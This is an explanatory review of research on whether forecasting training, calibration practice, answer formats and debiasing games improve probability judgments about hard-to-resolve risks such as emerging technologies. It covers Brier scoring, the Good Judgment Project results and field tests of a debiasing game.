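# Do structured elicitation tools improve judgment about emerging technology risks?

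## What structured elicitation is and how better judgment is measured

Structured elicitation is any fixed procedure for getting explicit estimates, usually probabilities, from people. Decision makers use it when they lack enough data. A health agency may need to know how many patients will survive ten years on a drug that has existed for three, or a government may want to know the chance that a new technology causes a disaster before 2050. The procedure turns what people know about the question into numbers that others can inspect, combine and, if the outcome is ever known, check.

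Structured elicitation follows a set procedure because casual estimates go wrong in regular ways. People judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind, or they adjust too little from the first number they hear. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) discusses both errors in its advice for health-care decision makers. It counts a method as structured if researchers prepare a protocol in advance and then use it, and it calls for each expert's belief to be expressed as a full probability distribution. Tools for estimating technology risk often ask for only a single probability, and the term "structured elicitation" covers those too.

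The tools differ a good deal in what they ask of people. Training teaches general habits of estimation. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, for instance, gave volunteers a module of about 45 minutes that taught them to look at classes of similar past events and to average several estimates. Debiasing goes after one known, systematic error: an analyst who tends to overrate a favoured answer might have to write down the best reasons against it before giving a number. An interactive model asks the user for the probability of each link in a chain and does the arithmetic. Someone who gives 50% that a technology exists by 2040, 40% that a careless group then gets hold of it, and 10% that a disaster follows ends up at 2%. (Decomposition is the general name for splitting a question into parts and combining the answers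 by rule.)

An expert protocol sets who answers, in what order, what they see of each other's answers and how the organisers combine those answers. In one case that Soares and colleagues describe, three melanoma specialists estimated how often a form of the cancer spreads to certain sites, then revised their estimates after reading each other's anonymous judgments and reasons. The researchers averaged the revised estimates. A survey is simpler because many people answer an identically worded question without discussing it.

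All of these produce numbers. To judge how good the numbers are, researchers need resolved questions, meaning questions with known outcomes, and a way to score forecasts against those outcomes.

### The Brier score

The usual measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. In its common form for yes/no events, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

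$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Take two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, and three events.

| Event | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central bank raises its interest rate | Happened | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| A parliament passes a bill | Happened | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
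| Two countries sign a treaty | Did not happen | 20% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.49 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.057** | | **0.165** |

Ben was closer on two of the three events but still has the worse score, because squaring the errors gives a large miss extra weight. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

Some studies use Brier's original version, which also adds the squared error for the "did not happen" outcome. This doubles every score on yes/no questions, so the scale runs from 0 to 2, Anna scores 0.113, Ben scores 0.33, and the person who always says 50% scores 0.5. Mellers and colleagues used this version in their tournament, where a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Comparing scores across papers without checking the scale can produce errors of a factor of two.

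The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, as Brier intended. He wrote that a forecaster who reports only 0s and 1s without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Suppose Anna believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. On the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. She therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

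A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier's example was a set of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the days apart could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.42. The difference between the two scores measures the forecaster's skill.

### Calibration, resolution and overconfidence

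Three events are too few to judge Anna or Ben as forecasters, so suppose both forecast the same 200 further events, half of which happen. Anna says 80% for 100 of them and 20% for the rest. In the first group 80 events happen, and in the second 20 do. She is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Ben sorts the events into the same two groups but says 95% and 5%, so he is badly calibrated. His resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, is as good as Anna's. A third forecaster, Carla, says 50% for every event. She is perfectly calibrated because half the events happen, but she has no resolution.

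The Brier score contains both qualities. Mellers and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which calibration stands for the size of the mismatch, so that zero is perfect:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

Variability depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.25 for everyone. Anna's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, Ben's is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25, or about 0.18, and Carla's is 0.25. The split matters for judging tools because the two parts are improved in different ways. Anyone who knew Ben's record could correct his forecasts without knowing anything about the events, by reading his 95% as 80% and his 5% as 20%. Carla needs information or insight that she lacks. A tool that only made Ben cautious enough to copy Carla would make his calibration perfect but his forecasts useless.

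Ben is overconfident, meaning that he is surer than his record warrants. Real forecasters are overconfident too, most visibly at the extremes. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues ran, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's open period were right only about 70% of the time. Psychologists also use the word more widely. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) separates overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Only the last of these is Ben's problem. In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore (2025) found mixed evidence that overconfidence is a stable trait, so researchers can't safely assume that someone who is overconfident on a trivia quiz will be overconfident elsewhere.

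Some people do score consistently well. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team behind the tournament work described above, which gave the label to the top 2% of its first-year participants. The label is based on a track record on resolved questions, which in that tournament stayed open for 102 days on average. It doesn't show whether a tool would make anyone else forecast well.

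### False confidence, and what a study can report

False confidence is a rise in stated confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. To detect it, researchers have to measure both confidence and accuracy, and they need a comparison group.

Suppose researchers randomly assign some analysts to use a new tool, leave the others to work as usual, and ask everyone the same yes/no questions. The unaided analysts are 70% sure of their answers on average and right 65% of the time. The analysts with the tool are 80% sure on average and also right 65% of the time. The tool has raised confidence by ten percentage points without improving accuracy. The extra confidence would have been justified if the tool's users had been right 75% of the time. Without the unaided group, the researchers would see a fifteen-point gap between confidence and accuracy but could not tell that analysts have a five-point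 gap even without the tool.

Testing the same people before and after they use a tool is no substitute, at least with real forecasting questions, because forecasts improve on their own as the deadline approaches. In the first year of the tournament, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 (on the 0-to-2 scale) in a question's first week and 0.31 in its last, so a tool introduced halfway through would have seemed to work even if it had no effect.

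Studies of elicitation tools report four kinds of outcome, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how close the estimates came to what happened, and it is the only one of the four that shows better judgment. Confidence is how sure people say they are, agreement is how close their estimates are to each other, and change of belief is how far their estimates moved.

Agreement within a panel doesn't show that its judgment has improved, because people can converge on a mistake. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) want to use agreement between teams of forecasters as a measure, but they concede that it "is no guarantee of truth" and may reflect misconceptions that the teams share. Researchers also define agreement differently. In the Delphi method, experts answer repeatedly and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Soares and colleagues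 report that Delphi studies have set the threshold for consensus anywhere from 51% to 80%.

Change of belief has the same weakness to a greater degree, because no one can tell whether a shift improved a forecast until the outcome is known. Karger and colleagues propose to score an explanation by how much it reduces the reader's squared error. Suppose an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so the explanation helped. If the event does not happen, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the explanation made the forecast worse.

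### Why emerging technology risks are hard to score

Everything so far assumes that outcomes become known, but for the risks of new technologies this often happens late, if at all. A question about catastrophe by 2070 will not resolve in time for the people who answered it to learn from the result. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) lists a long delay before feedback among the conditions usually associated with poor forecasting performance.

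Past cases are also few, which encourages people to judge forecasters by the handful of disasters that did occur. Doing so can reward forecasters who always predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always much too high. Over all cases, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On only the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

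Scoring every case avoids that problem but has another. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill. If something happens one time in a hundred, a person who always says 0% will average 0.01, which looks excellent. The score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. When a rare event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a squared error of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, although the second forecaster's probability was ten times lower.

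Karger and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for existential risks, which are threats to the survival of the human species. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same two forecasters would get −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who had said 0% would get minus infinity, which no later scores could offset.

A better scoring rule cannot make up for missing data, however. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for each of a long run of independent questions, and every one ends in "no". If 1% is right, the chance that all *n* questions end in "no" is 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance falls to the conventional 5% level, where 1% starts to look too high, only at about 300 questions. For a forecast of 0.1%, the same test takes about 3,000. Doctors know this as a rule of thumb. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,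 Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that when a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication cannot rule out a rate of 1%.

The two-year tournament had only 199 questions, on topics from elections to military clashes. Nobody has 300 independent questions about engineered pandemics or AI catastrophes, and questions on a single technology would not be independent, because one breakthrough could change the answers to dozens of them. Forecasts that are too low are easier to spot in principle, since a single "yes" counts heavily against a forecast of 0.1%, but nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it happened.

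Karger and colleagues suggest working around the problem with short-term questions whose answers may act as early warnings, and with what they call reciprocal scoring. In this method, proven forecasters work in separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast, so feedback takes days instead of decades. Earlier experiments by Karger and others support the method, finding that forecasts made this way were often as accurate as direct forecasts of the outcome. Those experiments could check accuracy only on questions that resolved soon, so they leave open whether the match holds for questions decades away. Karger and colleagues say no one yet knows how fast such predictive links fade.

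## Training forecasters and practising calibration

The best evidence that a short course can improve judgment comes from forecasting questions whose answers became known, mostly within months. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and submitted daily probabilities for events around the world. The Good Judgment Project, run by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

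The evidence on training comes from experiments within the Good Judgment Project. Its tournament win doesn't show that training works, because the project also used algorithms to weight and combine its members' forecasts. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine conditions, which crossed three training options (none, a scenario module or a probability module) with three ways of working: alone, alone but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts, or in online teams of up to 25. Everyone chose which questions to answer, could update their forecasts at any time and saw a leaderboard of Brier scores. The project paid people for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

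The volunteers were an unusual group. The project required them to have a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training and 83% were men. The results therefore show what a course does for educated people who like forecasting. Officials required to take a course might gain less, or they might gain more because they have more to learn.

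The tournament asked questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. According to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), IARPA wanted questions that were hard to predict and rejected those whose answers looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about the small probabilities that many people attach to catastrophes.

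### What the course covered

The scenario module asked people to challenge their assumptions and to work through best and worst cases, much as intelligence analysts already learn to do. The probability module covered comparison classes, averaging, statistical models and common biases. The researchers later merged the two, and by the third year the course had become CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym for ten principles. It took less than an hour and included pictures and short quizzes. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, give the full list:

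| Letter | Principle |
|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes: start from how often similar events have happened |
| H | Hunt: look for the facts that bear most on the question |
| A | Adjust: revise the forecast as news comes in |
| M | Models: use a mathematical or statistical one where it helps |
| P | Post-mortem: go back over old forecasts and learn from the misses |
| S | Select the right questions (in the fourth year: decide how much effort each question deserves) |
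| K | Know who holds power and what they want |
| N | Norms: consider the rules and habits that bind institutions |
| O | Others: take in political views that differ from one's own |
| W | Wildcards: leave room for accidents and rare shocks that nobody expects |

Chang and colleagues illustrate the first principle with the US intelligence estimates before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which analysts expressed high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction. By Chang and colleagues' count, only about 17% of countries in the Middle East had such weapons. Analysts could have had good reasons to estimate a probability far above 17%, but there is no record that they considered the figure.

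Comparison classes were also the principle most closely linked to accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. The forecasts behind the 580 explanations that cited comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for forecasts explained by untrained people. Among the four political principles (KNOW), taking in other perspectives was linked to significantly worse scores, and the other three had no significant link with accuracy.

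These are only correlations, though. People picked their own questions, and questions with many past cases to count may be easier. The best-supported part of the course is also the hardest to apply to emerging technology, because a forecaster can count past missile tests but not past catastrophes caused by a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### The size of the gain

Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four years. Chang and colleagues give the improvement as 6 to 11% in their abstract, although their figure for the second year is 12%. The table shows the scores behind those percentages, on the 0-to-2 scale, for people working alone. The last column converts each score into the probability that a person would have to assign to the right answer, every time, to earn that score on yes/no questions.

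| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 54% → 56% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 56% → 59% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 59% → 60% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 56% → 58% |

An hour of training thus raised the probability forecasters assigned to the right answer by one to three percentage points. This is a larger gain than it sounds, because the questions were hard and nobody did much better than guessing. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.5, and in the first year untrained forecasters beat that by 0.08 and trained ones by 0.12. The comparison is rough because some questions had more than two possible answers. The gap between trained and untrained forecasters was about half a standard deviation of individual scores in the first two years and about 0.3 standard deviations in the last two.

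Chang and colleagues analysed only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, which could have made the training look more effective than it was. In the first year, trained people attempted fewer questions than untrained people. The conditions started with 177 people on average, and the analysis kept 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 from the probability module and 113 from the scenario module. If the course caused less committed people to fall below the cut-off, the remaining trained forecasters would look better for reasons unrelated to what they learned.

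The analysis by Mellers and colleagues had no such cut-off and covered almost everyone assigned in the first year. It still found that both modules improved accuracy, the probability module more so. Only 7% of participants dropped out in the first year and 3% in the second. Selection may have inflated the percentages, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

The evidence is weaker for newcomers. Among people who joined in the second, third or fourth year, trained forecasters scored 10%, 3% and 7% better than untrained ones, but none of these differences was significant at the 5% level. The groups were small, at 44 to 119 people each. Returning forecasters showed clearer gains (13% in the second year and 9% in the third), but they had liked the work enough to come back.

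Forecasters who are more accurate on average can still be badly wrong on a single question. On 1 September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Their forecasts may still have been reasonable, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

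### Teams, practice and ability

Teams improved accuracy more than training did. In the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.26 in the last week of a question, while untrained people in teams averaged 0.16 (lower scores are more accurate). Training made no difference to teams in the last week and did not help them in the first, when trained teams averaged 0.40 and untrained teams 0.38. Untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, which suggests that training and teammates partly supplied the same things, such as a second opinion and a reason to check one's first guess.

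Discussion often makes groups more extreme, but Moore and colleagues suggest that these teams' success depended on their unusual circumstances. Members were strangers who met only on a website, and their sole purpose was to be accurate. They had no need to get along or impress one another. A panel of colleagues inside a ministry or an AI company would feel pressure to do both.

Superforecasters did better still. The project put the 60 top performers from the first year into five elite teams, which averaged 0.07 in the last week of a question. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The researchers did not keep a comparable group of top performers in ordinary conditions, so the effects of talent and elite teams can't be separated. Their record also doesn't show how well they judge AI, which they were asked about in the later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

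Taking part in an earlier year did not significantly improve accuracy. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, though, and trained people updated more often than untrained people (1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35 in the first year). Chang and colleagues tested whether this extra updating explained the effect of training. They found that it explained part of the effect in the first and third years, but they found nothing significant in the second and fourth. Even in the first year, extra updating accounted for only about 0.02 of the 0.12 gap in standardised scores. The training seems to have changed how people thought as well as how often they updated.

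People with higher numeracy and cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer, also tended to score better. The researchers found no consistent evidence that more able people gained more from the course than others. Training, practice, ability and motivation together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy between people.

### Whether training only made people surer

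Moore and colleagues used 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years to check whether courses of this kind only teach people to sound like forecasters, giving them false confidence. For each forecast, they measured confidence as the probability the person gave to the outcome they thought most likely. They then counted how often that outcome happened (the hit rate).

| Condition | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence (points) |
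|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training lowered average confidence by 1.4 points and raised the hit rate by 0.8, which halved overconfidence. Teamwork raised confidence by 0.9 points and the hit rate by 2.2, so the extra confidence was justified. Trained teams were overconfident by less than one point. This is the main evidence against the claim that training only makes people more confident. It is good evidence because the researchers assigned people at random, used real outcomes, and measured confidence and accuracy in every condition.

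Across all conditions, confidence averaged 65.4% and the hit rate was 63.3%, though the abstract gives overall overconfidence as 3%. Confidence and accuracy rose together as information came in. In the first month of the tournament, forecasters were 59.0% confident and right 57.0% of the time. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time. Because the questions changed over the years, Moore and colleagues also looked within each question as its deadline approached. Confidence and accuracy again rose at about the same rate, and a small gap remained between them. Overconfidence was worst in the 7.8% of forecasts that people made with certainty, of which only 84% came true.

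The effect of training did not fade over the season, which surprised Moore and colleagues, who suggest that regular Brier scores may have sustained it. Every forecaster received those scores, trained or not, so the experiment cannot show how long an hour's training lasts without feedback. Even untrained forecasters working alone were overconfident by less than the 9 points found in a review of earlier, mostly laboratory, studies. Moore and colleagues could not explain why. Calibration did not improve with years of experience.

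Other evidence suggests that good calibration is harder over long horizons. Moore and colleagues compare their results with Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, who had little training or feedback. Those experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, and by more than 20 points when they forecast long-term outcomes in their own fields. The tournament's questions stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 at most. Nobody has shown that an hour of CHAMPS KNOW training would remove a 20-point gap on questions that take decades to resolve.

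### Calibration practice with trivia

Calibration practice, a different approach from CHAMPS KNOW, has people answer many questions with known answers, state how sure they are, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. The hope is that this will also improve their judgment on questions whose answers nobody knows. Such improvement on tasks that differ from the ones practised is called transfer.

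In a classic experiment from *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved a good deal, and almost all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions found the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, so some trainees may have nothing to gain.

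The kind of feedback matters. Outcome feedback gives only the right answer, while performance feedback compares a person's confidence with their hit rate. In a task using slides of artworks, Stone and Opel (2000) gave people performance feedback or lessons on the subject. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence. The lessons improved resolution, making people better at telling the cases apart, but damaged calibration by raising overconfidence. A briefing on a new technology could do the same to a panel, since it teaches the subject but not the limits of what people know about it.

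Commercial courses have built on this research. One of the best known, from the consultant Douglas Hubbard's firm, Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours and uses two types of general-knowledge question. Participants judge statements such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus" as true or false and say how sure they are. They also give ranges they are 90% sure contain quantities such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. To check their confidence, they learn the equivalent bet test. Someone who claims to be 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if the answer is right and a spin of a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number.

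Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), tested the course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after it, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of large cities. On the ranges, they were badly overconfident before the course and much better calibrated afterwards. On the true/false questions, they started out underconfident and became more so. Improvement on one task was uncorrelated with improvement on the other.

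Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less sure, which helps only those who were too sure to begin with. The course materials encourage this, with frequent warnings about overconfidence and advice to start from extremely wide ranges. The scoring probably also contributed to the improvement on ranges, because a range counted as correct if it contained the true value, however wide it was. An analyst could score better by writing very wide ranges that would be useless to a decision maker. There was no untrained comparison group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice, though that is unlikely to explain opposite results on the two tasks.

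If the benefits didn't carry over from one kind of question about city populations to another, they seem unlikely to carry over to engineered pandemics. The same result raises a question about CHAMPS KNOW, which also worked partly by lowering confidence. In the tournament, however, accuracy rose as well, and Mellers and colleagues found that training improved resolution, which lower confidence alone would not have done.

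### Apps and automated feedback

*Calibrate Your Judgment* is a free online app for practising calibration, built in collaboration with the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes the app's thousands of questions, which range from trivia and simple arithmetic to politics. The app shows a score after every answer, and users can look up a curve that compares the probabilities they gave with how often they were right. The paper is about designing a score that helps people learn, but a well-designed score is not evidence that users' calibration improves.

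Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested calibration training outside trivia by having 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. Because the training was not specific to football, the result suggests some transfer between domains.

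This support is thin, however. The analysis relied on matching, which sorts people into broad bands by measured characteristics and compares trained and untrained people within each band. Matching cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as how much a student cared about the exercise. With only 52 forecasts in the season, some upsets could also shift everyone's scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result a proof of concept that needs further testing.

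Later experiments found no benefit from calibration feedback. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration of Confidence*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked people which of two cities was larger and how sure they were. One group received no training, another saw the right answers, and a third also saw a score for each answer and a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration in experiments with 610 and 871 participants. These results deserve more weight than the football study because the samples were several times larger and the test was easier to pass, with people practising on the same kind of question they were tested on.

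A more recent approach has people practise with an AI system that shows its confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a type linked to cancer. They practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were far more cautious than its accuracy justified. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its verdicts. Only the first group became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from about 0.06 to 0.04, where zero is perfect.

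They did not become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart, and everyone's accuracy rose by about three percentage points from just under 70%. They seem mostly to have copied the machine's cautious estimates. That helped because novices had been giving extreme answers, but the display might have hurt a group that was already too cautious, as Hubbard's course hurt the analysts' true/false answers.

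### Changing the answer format

If overconfidence comes from considering too few possibilities, changing the answer format might reduce it without any training. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) tested this idea in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. They use "overprecision" to mean being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, which leads people to give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate quantities.

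Haran and colleagues found that asking people to give a probability to every possible outcome significantly reduced overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a health official has to estimate how many cases of a disease a country will report next year. Asked for a 90% range, she might write 10,000 to 20,000, and ranges like this might miss the true number far more than one time in ten. In their format, she sees all possible outcomes divided into bands (0 to 5,000, 5,000 to 10,000 and so on up to the maximum) and gives each band a probability, with a total of 100%. She has to decide whether 25,000 to 30,000 cases is impossible or merely unlikely. If she gives that band 6% and the lowest one 6%, the range between them covers at most 88%, so her 90% range has to be wider.

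Later work casts doubt on how general this remedy is. Hu and Simmons (2023) argue that differences between the methods being compared had confounded earlier research. When they removed those differences and asked people about sports games and other people's preferences, giving a full distribution usually made people more overconfident in their predictions. The earlier finding concerns the width of a range, while this one concerns how sure people are of a favoured prediction. Someone might therefore draw wider ranges for case numbers and still become surer of a yes/no forecast after giving a full distribution.

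The Good Judgment Project had all its forecasters put a probability on every possible answer to a question, partly because of this line of research. That may be one reason why even untrained people were only 4 points overconfident, but the project did not assign anyone to a different format, so its data cannot show whether the format helped. Changing the format has one practical advantage over practice. It affects the estimate people are giving at that moment, so they don't have to transfer a skill from trivia to the question a decision maker cares about.

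### Practice when no answers arrive

Almost all of these studies involve feedback, which forecasters of long-run risks do not get. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain why this matters even for an ideal forecaster. If she learns the outcome of each event before forecasting the next, she should always expect to be well calibrated. If she forecasts a set of similar events without learning the outcomes, she should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. They conclude that training people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

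Suppose a forecaster has ten questions about what AI systems will be able to do by 2040, and she believes that all ten depend on one breakthrough with a 30% chance of happening. She should forecast 30% for each question. But either all ten events will happen or none will, so her 30% forecasts will come true 100% or 0% of the time, and she will look badly calibrated even if 30% was correct. Trivia questions don't have this problem, since knowing Shakespeare's date of birth doesn't help anyone estimate the distance to Mars. Learning one answer early would let her correct the other nine forecasts, but all ten questions stay open until 2040, so she has to forecast without that feedback.

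## Two tools for intelligence analysts: a debiasing game and a matrix of hypotheses

Researchers can spot some errors of judgment without waiting years for an outcome. Someone who looks only for evidence in favour of a theory is making a mistake even if the theory turns out to be true. A 2005 report to the US president found that intelligence analysts had accepted information that fitted their view of Iraq's weapons and rejected information that contradicted it. Researchers have run controlled tests of two tools meant to prevent this kind of error, a computer game that trains people in advance and a table that analysts fill in while they work.

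### The Sirius games

IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournament, paid for the games through a programme called Sirius. The agency chose six biases that it thought affected every kind of intelligence analysis, and the developers built two games, each about an hour long and covering three of the biases.

| Game | Bias | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| First | Confirmation bias | Seeking and reading evidence in ways that favour what one already believes |
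| First | Bias blind spot | Thinking oneself less biased than one's peers |
| First | Fundamental attribution error | Explaining behaviour by a person's character and neglecting their situation |
| Second | Anchoring | Giving too much weight to the first number or fact one meets |
| Second | Representativeness | Judging how probable something is by how much it resembles a typical case |
| Second | Projection | Assuming that other people think and feel as one does |

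In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour and tries to clear her of a crime. The player has to make judgments on thin evidence, such as how to test a hunch. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, and the game shows players how biased their own choices were and sets practice problems. In one type of problem, a cook replaces a cake's usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake turns out well. To test a hunch that the honey made the difference, it is better to go back to sugar and keep the other two changes than to bake another cake with honey, as a player may want to do. If the cake with sugar is just as good, the honey wasn't the reason.

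*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared each game with a 30-minute video about the same three biases. The researchers randomly assigned people recruited in Pittsburgh to play the game once or watch the video once. The laboratory session was completed by 243 people in the first experiment and 238 in the second. Everyone took a test of bias before the training, immediately afterwards, and online 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows how far average bias scores fell from their starting level.

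| Training | Drop immediately | Drop at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

The first game clearly beat its video at both points. The second game's lead over its video had narrowed at 12 weeks and just missed statistical significance, and the video had worked equally well against anchoring from the start. The videos were better at teaching people to recognise bias. On a test covering the first three biases, viewers scored 69 out of 100 straight after the training and players scored 59. Recognising a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it. Players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the first game had not taught, and that improvement was still there after eight weeks.

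Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of each drop could have come from taking a similar test several times. But players of the first game improved more than twice as much as viewers of the video, and practice can't explain that difference because both groups took the same tests. The comparison between game and video is therefore more reliable than the size of either drop. Four of the paper's six authors had helped make the first game, but a third party reanalysed the data for the sponsor and confirmed the results.

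### A business case with a hidden test

Laboratory participants know they are being tested, and answering a bias questionnaire isn't the same as making a decision. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, therefore tested whether the first game would change a decision that students did not connect with it. Almost all of the 318 graduate students on a course at HEC Paris, a business school, signed up for a free session with the game. Within the same few weeks, they solved a business case in an ordinary class, with different teachers and no mention of the game. The researchers compared students who had played the game before solving the case with those who had not.

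In the case, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to choose between staying in a race, which risked an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, which meant a large, certain loss. The researchers had adapted an existing case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The story and the payoffs made racing attractive. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures and seemed to show no pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without failures. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

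Among the 290 students who were sure they did not know the case, 72.2% of the untrained chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained, a difference of 13 percentage points. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports this as a 29% reduction, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which is the relative reduction the two percentages imply. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. Students who had played the game more than six weeks earlier chose to race at a similar rate to those who had played it within the previous 11 days.

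Trained students were also less confident in their choice, by 0.43 of a step on a seven-step scale from 50% to 100%, or about 3.6 percentage points. The game therefore improved the decision without causing false confidence, although most trained students still chose wrongly.

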